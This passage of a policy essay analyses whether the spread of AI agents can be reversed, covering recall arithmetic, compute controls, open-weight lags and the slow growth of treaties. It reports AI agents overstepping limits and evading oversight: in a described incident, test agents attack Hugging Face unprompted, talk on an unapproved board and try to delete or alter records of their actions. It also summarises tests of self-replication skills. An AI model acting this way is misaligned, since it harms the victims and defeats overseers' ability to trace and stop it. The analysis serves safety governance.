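An agent with legal rights to property could hold a bank account, pay for its own hosting and hire lawyers. Such agents are still hypothetical. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026), an analysts' note for investors, finds that markets do not yet price agents as economic actors, because of limits on their scope, controls, supervision and lifespan. Agents with property would not be hard to find, since they would pay their bills under their own names, but they would be hard to remove, because they could contest the decision in court and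 spend money on politics like any company. However, a court could fine an agent that owns property, and agents that can earn money lawfully have less reason to hide. Property rights might therefore make it easier to discipline individual agents but harder to reduce their number.

### The recall threshold

The faster the copies multiply, the larger the share that inspectors must remove to shrink the population. For example, if the population grows by 20 percent a month and inspectors remove a share r of the copies, it is multiplied each month by 1.2 × (1 − r). The population shrinks only if this factor is below 1, so r must exceed 0.2/1.2, or about 17 percent.

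| Share removed each month | Monthly change | Population after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | +20% | 79 times the starting number |
| 15% | +2% | 161% of the starting number |
| 20% | −4% | 38% of the starting number |

A population of AI agents shrinks only if the share of copies removed each month exceeds g/(1 + g), where g is the monthly growth rate. This threshold is just under 5 percent for copies that grow by 5 percent a month, and 50 percent for copies that double every month. Near the threshold, a small difference in removal effort determines whether the population grows or shrinks.

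The calculation assumes that all copies are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a tenth of the copies are well hidden, and that inspectors remove only 5 percent of these each month but 30 percent of the rest. The average removal rate is initially 27.5 percent, well above the threshold, and after eight months the population has fallen by half. But the number of hidden copies grows by 14 percent a month. Within a year and a half the total passes its starting number, and almost every remaining copy is hidden, because inspection has selected for concealment.

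The removal rate needed to stop growth also depends on the size of the population. If 100,000 copies grow by 20 percent a month, an inspectorate must remove 20,000 a month to hold the population steady. If the copies spread at that rate for a year before the inspectorate opens, there will be almost 900,000 of them, and it will need about nine times the staff to prevent further growth.

Removing copies of an agent requires an institution that can find them, order a host in another country to disconnect them, and check that the host obeyed. Premise 2 is therefore partly a claim about governments, and it overlaps with premise 3. An effective recall system makes the spread of agents much easier to reverse, and without one even slow growth is enough to make it permanent. This suggests that the most urgent institution may be a fairly narrow one, which would only locate and stop agents and would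 leave later governments able to decide what agents should be like.

### How many agents there are

Inspectors cannot know whether they are removing 15 or 20 percent of AI agents without a good count of the total, which nobody has. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) presents a forecast by the market research firm IDC of more than one billion agents worldwide by 2029. *Agentic AI statistics 2026*, a compilation by the web-hosting company Hostinger (2026), puts that total at roughly 40 times the number active in 2025, which implies about 25 million in that year. The IDC figure comes from a commercial model of adoption, and the 2025 figure is second-hand. Both also depend on what counts as one agent, since a program that serves a thousand customers at once could count as one or as a thousand.

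The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has noted that little public data exists on where and how people deploy agents. It instead analysed 177,436 tools, from November 2024 to February 2026, that developers had published for agents to use. This is good evidence that the market is active, but it doesn't show how many agents there are, because a tool may have no users or a million.

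Surveys of firms are more informative about economic dependence, and they suggest that it was still shallow in 2026. In an August McKinsey survey, about 40 percent of organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion had deployed agents at scale, up 13 percentage points in a year, according to NDTV's *Firms Bet Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain*. The share among smaller firms was 22 percent, up only one point. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, reported by Inc. Russia, about 15 percent described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, while 42 percent were testing a small number. The same article says that Cisco, which makes networking equipment, gives each manager a budget for AI use. Managers can switch off an agent that is not worth its cost, so reversal is a routine decision, at least within Cisco.

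Replacing one company's agents with another's may be hard. Tata Consultancy Services surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries. According to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, 90 percent of them consider the freedom to use different AI models and providers when they invest, but only 7 percent of companies have plans to keep operating through a change of provider. Only 10 percent let agents make decisions in several business functions without human approval. Most firms could therefore still go back to human decisions, but few have planned for the change of provider that a recall of unwanted agents would require.

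Some people who run these systems worry about the trend. IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026) mentions organisations with thousands of agents. John Cannava, chief information officer of the software company Ping, told the outlet that development teams have run ahead of any agreed design, and that the longer the market goes without one, "the harder it is to get the genie back in the bottle".

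### Models that anyone can download

The spread of an AI capability becomes technically irreversible when a developer publishes the weights of a model that has it, so the time open-weight models take to match the best closed models matters a great deal. Until they do, the capability exists only on servers that a few companies control. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate.

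Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. The newsletter Interconnects interprets Epoch AI's general index as showing that the gap has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It adds that such indices may misjudge the lag in agentic abilities because they test models in simple, standard set-ups, without the software a model uses when it works as an agent. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made closed models profitable.

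A government would therefore have about half a year, perhaps less, to study a new capability while withdrawal was still possible. Some harmful traits will take longer than that to notice. A ban on publishing the riskiest models would extend the time, but a rule that bound only American developers would not stop Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which make several of the strongest open-weight models.

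A downloaded model doesn't improve after its release unless its users adapt it or give it better tools, and even then newer models will usually outperform it. If the danger is that certain agents win customers and money from others, a copy that nobody can delete may still lose to newer models and fall out of use. Being outdated reduces the danger less when the harm doesn't depend on outperforming rivals, as when a model can break into poorly defended systems.

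### Agents that copy themselves

In most of these cases a person decides to run each copy. An agent that could copy itself onto new machines and pay for them could multiply without that decision and without an owner. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of the necessary skills, in four groups: obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new machines, and staying there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

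The institute reports results for 11 of its 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. The institute judged that they were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would have to complete every stage undetected. It had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. The UK government (2025), which published the findings on 18 December, also described them as controlled tests, not real-world use.

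The caveat matters, but it may not last. An agent with a 60 percent chance of passing each of four independent stages completes all four about 13 percent of the time. At 90 percent per stage, it completes all four about 66 percent of the time. Self-replication could therefore go from rare to common fairly quickly as agents improve at each stage. These figures are illustrative, because the real stages are neither equally hard nor independent. The institute's results cover only models released by October 2025, so they are weak evidence about what the stronger models of 2026 can do.

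### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarises the independent investigation by METR, an institute that evaluates AI systems. Roughly 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The agents were trying to get past a common hacking test, and no human had told them to attack anyone.

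The most serious part of the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* records that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, and that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. It connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, and started to contain the agents the same day.

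These agents had not proliferated in the sense of premise 2. They had one owner, OpenAI, which had strong reasons to stop them and began to do so as soon as it understood what was happening. It was delayed because it did not at first recognise its own agents as the cause, and some of the agents had tried to delete or alter records of what they did. According to the Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

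If one of the best-equipped AI companies needed nine days to identify agents in its own tests, inspectors would probably need longer to trace an unknown owner's agents through rented machines in several countries. How much a nine-day delay matters depends on how fast the agents are copied. At 20 percent growth a month, their population would grow by about 6 percent in nine days, which a recall could easily offset, but if it doubled every day, it would reach 512 times its original size.

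### Chips as the means of recall

The best argument that the spread of agents can be reversed is that they need *compute*, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. Large data centres are harder to hide or copy than software. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which gave states a physical material to track when they tried to limit nuclear weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, claims in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99 percent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare.

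If this is right, it changes the calculation of how hard agents would be to recall. The copies in the example grew by 20 percent a month without limit, but real copies would need machines. At that rate, agents that filled a tenth of the chips available to them would fill all of them after about 13 months. After that, they could multiply only as fast as their owners found more chips or learned to use them more efficiently. Outsiders with only 1 percent of the world's compute therefore could not run most of its agents, however large their advantage in each generation, unless each of their agents needed much less compute. This is a serious objection to any forecast in which uncontrolled agents simply outgrow the rest.

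The 99 percent figure is one side's estimate, which Kokotajlo offers to show that a treaty on AI development could be verified. He argues that a secret project with a few smuggled chips could not keep up with open projects. This is plausible for training the strongest models, but running agents takes far less compute. If the world's compute could support the billion agents that IDC forecasts, and each agent needed the same amount, 1 percent of it would support ten million.

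For now, the scarcity of computing power supports the case that the spread of AI agents can be reversed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them. When computing power is expensive, owners have reason to shut down agents that achieve little, and unlicensed agents have to pay high prices for it or steal it.

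Cheaper and smaller models make the spread of AI agents harder to reverse. RedMonk (2026) compares two open models of similar size on a test of school mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model from July 2023 scored 15 percent, and an 8-billion-parameter model from May 2026 scored 93 percent. The test is now too easy to distinguish good models from one another, and it doesn't measure the ability to run a business or evade inspectors. But broader evidence supports the same trend. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year.

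The strongest open-weight models remain too large for home computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of more than forty consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Anyone may download the model, but to use it, most people will have to rent machines from a company that governments can regulate.

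As with old downloads, how long control over chips remains useful depends on whether the danger comes from an agent's absolute ability or its ability relative to other agents. If agents become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, governments have about a year after the first data-centre model reaches that level before a version can run on home computers. If the danger comes from agents that outcompete others, control over data centres may help for much longer, because agents on home computers will usually be a year behind and may remain a minority. Premise 1 is mostly about competition, so controlling compute gives governments a better way to recall agents that pose this danger than agents misused by criminals or terrorists.

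### Being able to recall agents and choosing to

A government that controlled every large data centre would still have to decide to use that control. Closing a data centre stops useful agents along with harmful ones, and would do the most harm to people who had come to rely on lawful agents. A more selective recall requires operators to know which agents run on their machines and what those agents do, and OpenAI did not find this out quickly enough in July 2026. Control over chips therefore makes reversal technically easier, but does much less to reduce the economic and political obstacles.

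Ordinary users may resist a recall too. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people in the United Kingdom and found that 33 percent had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. It also studied an online forum for users of an AI companion service, where members posted more than thirty times as often as usual during one outage, and many described anxiety, low mood or disturbed sleep. People who post on such a forum are probably more attached than the average user, and we can infer little about a permanent recall from an outage of a few hours. But a politician who proposed a recall would be trying to take away something part of the public cares about.

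This kind of attachment is a political obstacle now, and in a generation it could change people's values. Most users today remember living without AI agents and could compare the two ways of life. People who grow up with agents won't be able to make that comparison from experience, and they will probably ask agents for advice about whether to keep using them.

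## How fast coordination institutions mature

Premise 3 is that, at the present pace, AI agents will proliferate before adequate coordination institutions exist. Testing it requires a way to tell how far an institution has developed, because governments often announce agreements years before those agreements change anyone's behaviour.

### Five stages

*Institutional maturity* is the stage an institution has reached, out of five:

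1. Talks: the parties meet to discuss the problem.
2. Agreed rules: they settle on a text that says what each must or must not do.
3. Rules in force: the text binds them.
4. Working verification: the others will probably catch a party that breaks the rules, and soon enough to respond.
5. Enforcement against a major power: someone can make even a state like the United States or China stop breaking the rules, or pay heavily for it.

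The trading firm example helps show which stage institutions must reach for the argument to hold. Each firm earns 100 per round if all of them keep human review, 130 if it alone drops review, and 90 if they all drop it. If nobody checks compliance, a rule requiring review changes nothing even when it is in force, because a firm that alone breaks it still earns 130.

Now suppose the firms inspect one another after every round, and all abandon the review as soon as they catch a cheat. The cheat gains 30 in the first round and loses 10 in each later round, so cheating is a mistake for any firm that expects more than three further rounds. If inspectors take four rounds to notice, the cheat gains 120, and it takes twelve further rounds of losses to cancel that gain.

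Quick verification can therefore sustain a rule without police, but the penalty in this example is a return to the competition the rule was meant to prevent. That penalty also deters only parties that care about later rounds. If a government believed that a few undetected rounds would give it an AI lead nobody could close, it would need a stronger reason to comply, such as the threat of losing chips or trade. For the argument to hold, institutions must therefore reach at least stage 4, and stage 5 if any major power thinks it can win by cheating. Assadi names asymmetric information and commitment problems among the obstacles that stop rational parties from coordinating. Verification reduces the first and enforcement reduces the second.

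### How long earlier institutions took

The table gives dates for the stages in seven cases. "Talks" means the year formal negotiations began. Some dates are matters of judgement.

| Case | Talks | Agreed rules | In force | Working verification | Enforcement against a major power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946 | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1954 | 1956 | 1957 | 1962 | Never |
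| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 1972, with serious gaps | Never |
| Montreal Protocol | 1982 | 1987 | 1989 | About 1990 | 1995, in part |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1992 | 1997 | 1997 | Never |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1981 | 1987 | 1988 | 1988 | Never |
| Nuclear accident notification convention | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | None planned | None planned |

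Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in June 1946, an international authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear activity, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. Neither side would move first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The plan failed even though only two governments really had to agree, so a small number of parties does not guarantee success.

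Treaties take longer to enter into force when more states must ratify them first. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, which took almost four years to gather after it opened for signature. The nuclear accident notification convention needed the consent of only three states and took effect a month after its adoption.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, succeeded largely because cheap substitutes were available. The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. A few large companies made most CFCs and expected to sell the replacements too, so governments were asking industry to change products, which is far easier than asking it to do without them. No such substitute exists for a weapon that gives its owner an advantage, or for an AI agent that does a firm's work at a tenth of the cost.

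CFCs were also easy to monitor, because they mix into the atmosphere and scientists can measure them from anywhere. In 2018, researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and within a year others had traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Nuclear inspectors had a harder task. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they mainly checked the sites that states declared, and after the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. The IAEA's board took until 1997 to approve a stronger model agreement, which states were free to refuse.

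The table's last column is nearly empty. The closest to a success is the Montreal Protocol's handling of Russia, which told the other members in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline. They restricted its exports of the banned chemicals and offered money to help it comply, and Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. But Russia was poor at the time and had admitted the problem. The United States concluded in 2014 that Russia had broken the INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, but could not make Russia comply and left the treaty in 2019.

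An institution that can discipline an unwilling major power would therefore be almost unprecedented. If the argument for slowing AI depends on reaching stage 5 in full, history strongly supports premise 3 but also suggests that a slowdown of any plausible length would end before such an institution existed. The argument is more promising if stage 4 is enough. The INF Treaty had no enforcement body, yet the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it, and inspections began a month after it took effect.

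### What recent shocks achieved

The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is the usual example of governments acting quickly. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Experts finished a draft convention by mid-August, governments adopted it on 26 September, and it took effect on 27 October.

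The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was negotiated quickly, partly because it required little of states. A state that has an accident must report what happened, where and when to any country the radiation may reach. The convention requires no inspections, and no state has to give up a reactor or a weapon. The drafters also had guidelines on the same subject, which the IAEA had published the year before.

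Syria is a better example of how a shock can speed up verification. In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. By mid-September, Syria had applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention under American and Russian pressure. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, and the last of Syria's declared chemicals left the country the following June. This took only ten months because the convention already had trained inspectors, a list of banned chemicals and methods for destroying them. Even so, Syria had not declared everything, and its forces used sarin again in 2017.

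The discovery of Iraq's secret programme was a shock too, but the stronger inspection agreement still took six years. Shocks usually seem to speed up the early stages, but they speed up verification mainly when inspectors and methods are already available.

### AI on the same scale

Governments began holding summits on AI safety in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England about the risks of the most capable systems. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the final statement, and a fourth summit followed in New Delhi a year later. None of the four summits produced a rule that binds a government, so they remain at stage 1, with some voluntary promises by companies.

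National AI safety institutes formed a network in November 2024 with ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union but not China. Its members have jointly tested AI models, including agents. This testing is useful preparation for verification, since inspectors would need reliable tests, but the network has no right to enter data centres and no treaty to verify.

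In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue's first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is meant to summarise evidence without prescribing policy. Nearly every country can take part in the dialogue, so it is unlikely to produce strict rules.

The European Union's AI Act has matured further than any of these. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it took effect in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared during those 40 months, and legislators had to add duties for general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission fine the developers of such models from August 2026. But in July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk uses were due to apply, an amendment postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed another group of duties from August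 2027 to August 2028.

The Act is therefore at stage 3 and has begun stages 4 and 5 against companies. It can affect competition outside Europe because foreign firms must obey it to serve European customers. However, it exempts military uses and cannot limit what American or Chinese firms do at home.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers some of the most important AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is at stage 2 because the companies have agreed to a text that no court can enforce. Independent auditors could later provide some verification inside the United States, but a Chinese government worried about American AI has no obvious reason to trust auditors hired by American companies.

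### The United States and China

An agreement that binds all the main powers must include the United States and China. Their officials first met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed in 2026. In Manhattan on 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls, one of the main disputes between the two countries. Six days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next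 round in November. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry counted an exchange during September's trade consultations as the first round.

The two governments reached the agreement about ten weeks after Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it. The timing fits the idea that shocks produce institutions, but they were also working on tariffs and a trade truce and had other reasons to want a success.

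The channel resembles the convention that followed Chernobyl but is much less detailed. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. A stolen model, an intrusion by an agent and a market crash might all count as incidents. Experts finished a draft answering the equivalent questions about reactors less than four months after Chernobyl, but the questions about AI were still open four months after the Hugging Face attack.

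Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what the November round might cover. The two sides would first agree on which risks count as major and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what follows if one fails to report. Such rules would take the channel to stage 2. The commentary adds that without reports there would be no record of cases showing how the risks develop.

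Bessent's stated aims were similar but milder, and none would limit what either country builds. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, establishing shared practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and creating a direct channel for serious incidents.

President Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans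 in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance. They would have to decide, for instance, whether a commander may approve a whole operation at once or must approve each strike.

It is unclear whether the separate dialogue between officials took place in November as planned. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the confirmed date. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, described the meeting as upcoming and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Even if the meeting went ahead, the US-China effort would be at stage 1, with an unwritten understanding about military decisions and a channel both sides accepted in principle.

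Ordinary bureaucratic delay also slows these institutions. Trump and Xi's May 2026 summit led to a Board of Trade, which held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That meeting took about six months to arrange, even though both sides saw quick gains in the subject. George Chen, a consultant interviewed in the article, thought farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

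Political opposition may be a greater obstacle than slow procedure. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thought that Trump was willing to talk because he felt confident of America's lead. If so, a Chinese breakthrough might end that willingness.

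### Treaties and the growth of AI abilities

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Estimates published in 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic suggest that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double 12 times during a four-year treaty process and 30 times during a ten-year one.

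IDC forecasts a billion agents by 2029, about 40 times the number in 2025. That implies a doubling roughly every nine months, which is slower than the previous rate. The table applies both rates to processes of different lengths. One row starts at the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where the American and Soviet leaders came close to a deal on the missiles that the INF Treaty later banned.

| Process | Length | Growth in task length | Growth in number of agents |
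|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to a convention in force | 6 months | 3 times | 1.6 times |
| Reykjavik to the first INF inspections | 21 months | 38 times | 5 times |
| A four-year treaty process | 4 years | 4,096 times | 40 times |
| A ten-year treaty process | 10 years | About a billion times | About 10,000 times |

The ten-year figures show why such extrapolation deserves little confidence. In 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A billion times 16 hours is more than eight million years of full-time work for one person, and no one knows what a task of that length would be. Shortages of chips, electricity or money would probably slow the trend long before then. The doubling time is also uncertain. If it were seven months, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025, task length would grow about 116-fold in four years rather than 4,096-fold.

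Even if the trend continued exactly, longer tasks would not make every rule obsolete. A law that requires owners to register their agents works equally well whether the agents can work alone for a day or a year. A rule that bans particular tests or model sizes becomes outdated much faster. Negotiators can also make rules easy to update. For example, members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a vote that binds them all, without each country having to ratify the change.

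The number of agents is closer to the subject of premise 3, but the forecast does not show how many separate owners those agents would have. For selection, the most important timescale is the length of an agent generation. In the earlier example with monthly generations, a four-year treaty process would end just as agents with the unwanted trait became the majority, even if AI models had stopped improving when the talks began.

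### Slow progress or sudden bursts

On a pessimistic reading, AI institutions are already too late. Three years of summits have produced no binding international rule, and the European Union postponed some of its own AI requirements just before they were due to apply. If formal US-China talks on limits had begun in September 2026 and moved as slowly as those on chemical weapons, inspections would start in 2043. At the pace of the Montreal Protocol, the rules would take effect in 2033. Both dates are years after 2029, the year the IDC forecast is for.

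But these averages include long periods in which at least one government did not want a deal. The INF talks began in November 1981, and the Soviet delegation walked out two years later. After the Reykjavik summit, the two sides took only 14 months to sign the treaty and another seven to send inspectors. If political will over AI shifted in a similar way at the end of 2026, inspections could begin in the autumn of 2028. If the two governments instead needed as long as the whole INF process took, inspections would begin in the middle of 2033.

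Historical rates, including the pace of the 1980s, may also be a poor guide to how fast future institutions will mature. Assadi notes that for most of history no one had the technology for a world government that could solve global coordination problems, so past failures to choose the future are limited evidence that later attempts will fail. Advanced AI might help enforce rules, and reliable lie detection, if invented, might let governments trust promises they can't check today. These tools would support premise 3 only if they arrive and governments adopt them before agents spread widely.

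The more optimistic reading also depends on when the shock comes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes in war would recur until a catastrophic one forced everyone to reconsider. Before then, he wanted governments to study specific ways AI errors could start or escalate a war. With competing agents, a disaster that changes minds might come only after the agents had proliferated, and a new institution would then have to recall agents as well as limit them. The Hugging Face attack was an early warning in this respect, because all the agents still belonged to one company.

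Premise 3 is therefore probably true for stages 4 and 5 on the present course. The best reason to doubt it is that political will could change quickly, as it did after Reykjavik. But the negotiators of 1986 had already spent years on draft texts, and the United States and the Soviet Union had long experience of counting each other's missiles. Negotiators on AI lack that groundwork, and in November 2026 the United States and China had yet to explain what would count as an AI incident.

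## Kinds of slowdown and what each would hold back

Premise 4 is that a feasible slowdown would yield stronger institutions. Those institutions will come too late if agents keep spreading while governments negotiate, so the slowdown has to slow the spread of agents. Most proposals aim to delay more capable models, but the number of agents could still double every year even if a government stopped the creation of such models.

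### What a slowdown can limit

A slowdown can limit *training runs*, for example by banning those that use more than a set amount of computation. It can limit *automated AI research*, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. This research could lead to an *intelligence explosion*, where AIs build better AIs faster and faster. A slowdown can also limit *compute*, by restricting how many chips companies make or own. Finally, it can limit *deployment and copying*, by restricting how many agents may run and who may run them.

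The table compares their effects, assuming that everyone obeys the rule.

| What the slowdown limits | Delay to more capable models | Delay to the spread of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Long | Short: owners can still copy existing models |
| Automated AI research | Long, if research would otherwise accelerate | Short, for the same reason |
| Compute | Moderate: better algorithms still help | Long, unless agents come to need much less compute |
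| Deployment and copying | Short | Long |

A slowdown can delay better models while speeding up the spread of agents. Daniel Kokotajlo suggests a slowdown that would do this in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He estimates that the leading AI companies use perhaps half their compute for research and training, and he would require them to use 20 percent for this and 80 percent for serving customers. He guesses that progress would slow by 25 or 50 percent. But customers' share of compute would rise from 50 to 80 percent, so the same data centres could run 60 percent more agents. Kokotajlo also expects prices to fall a little, which would attract more agent owners.

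Halting all training would not stop agents from spreading either. In the same interview, Kokotajlo predicts that even if AI progress stopped at once, the next 20 years would bring as much change as the internet did, because firms have barely explored what existing models can do. A halt would indirectly limit the spread somewhat, because weaker models suit fewer jobs and demand for agents would level off sooner.

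A direct limit on deployment would slow the growth in agents much more. IDC's forecast implies that the number of agents doubles every nine months, which would make it about 100 times larger in five years. If governments issued permits for agents and let the total grow by 20 percent a year, it would be only 2.5 times larger.

Governments would have to check such a limit inside data centres, but this is no harder in principle than checking training. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, governments could verify rules on both development and deployment in data centres within a few years. In one scheme, they would install special-purpose hardware in each data centre and build a facility, verified by both sides, where they could run checks without exposing private data. So technical difficulty doesn't explain why so few proposals limit the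 number of agents. A more likely reason is that most of the people who write them fear superintelligence more than competition.

### What starts a slowdown and what ends it

In *evaluation-triggered pausing*, a developer tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If it finds one and lacks adequate safeguards, it stops training or withholds the model. Several AI companies have put such triggers in their safety policies since 2023. The approach is attractive because nobody gives up anything until a danger appears.

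But these tests examine one model at a time. A model could pass all of them, and ten million copies could still compete on behalf of rival owners who reward cutting corners. A trigger based on the institutional argument would test the inspectors instead. For example, governments could issue new permits only while inspectors could trace every agent in a random sample to its owner within a day. If inspection fell behind, growth would stop until it caught up.

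Other proposals ask for a fixed amount of time. A letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "an extra year or two" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Within two days, President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI and said that the only one it needed was a strong, smart president. The White House accord later that month did not address pace.

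Two years would be enough to negotiate an agreement at the pace of the INF talks after Reykjavik, but AI negotiators lack the groundwork that arms negotiators had by 1986. If companies slowed only the development of their best models and deployment continued at the rate IDC forecasts, the number of agents would multiply by 2.5 in one extra year and by more than six in two.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario from July 2026 with more than a dozen technical supplements. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the nonprofit AI Futures Project calls its plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

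Kokotajlo, a co-author, explained its four principles to 80,000 Hours. *Buying time* means banning intelligence explosions, so that AI keeps improving at roughly the pace of recent decades. *Total research transparency* means companies publish what happens in their training data centres, including their designs and methods, while the data centres that serve customers stay private. *Broad diffusion* means many companies in many countries reach a similar level of ability, which the ban and the published research make possible. *Reversible progress* means that if the deal breaks down, both sides lose the computing power they have built since it began.

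The plan starts when a US president decides in 2028 or 2029 that the race has become too dangerous. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries declare their compute and the whole world pauses new training runs while negotiators work out the details. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the next steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips through their size, power use and sales records, and expect to find 98.5 percent of them. They then move these chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.

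Each government, rather than a world regulator, regulates its own companies, and every other government can check what those companies do. In the early 2030s, companies train better models under a ceiling on ability, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, they stop at "top-expert level", where an AI is as good as the best human in nearly every profession but not much better. They put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. If that work fails, the pause can continue indefinitely.

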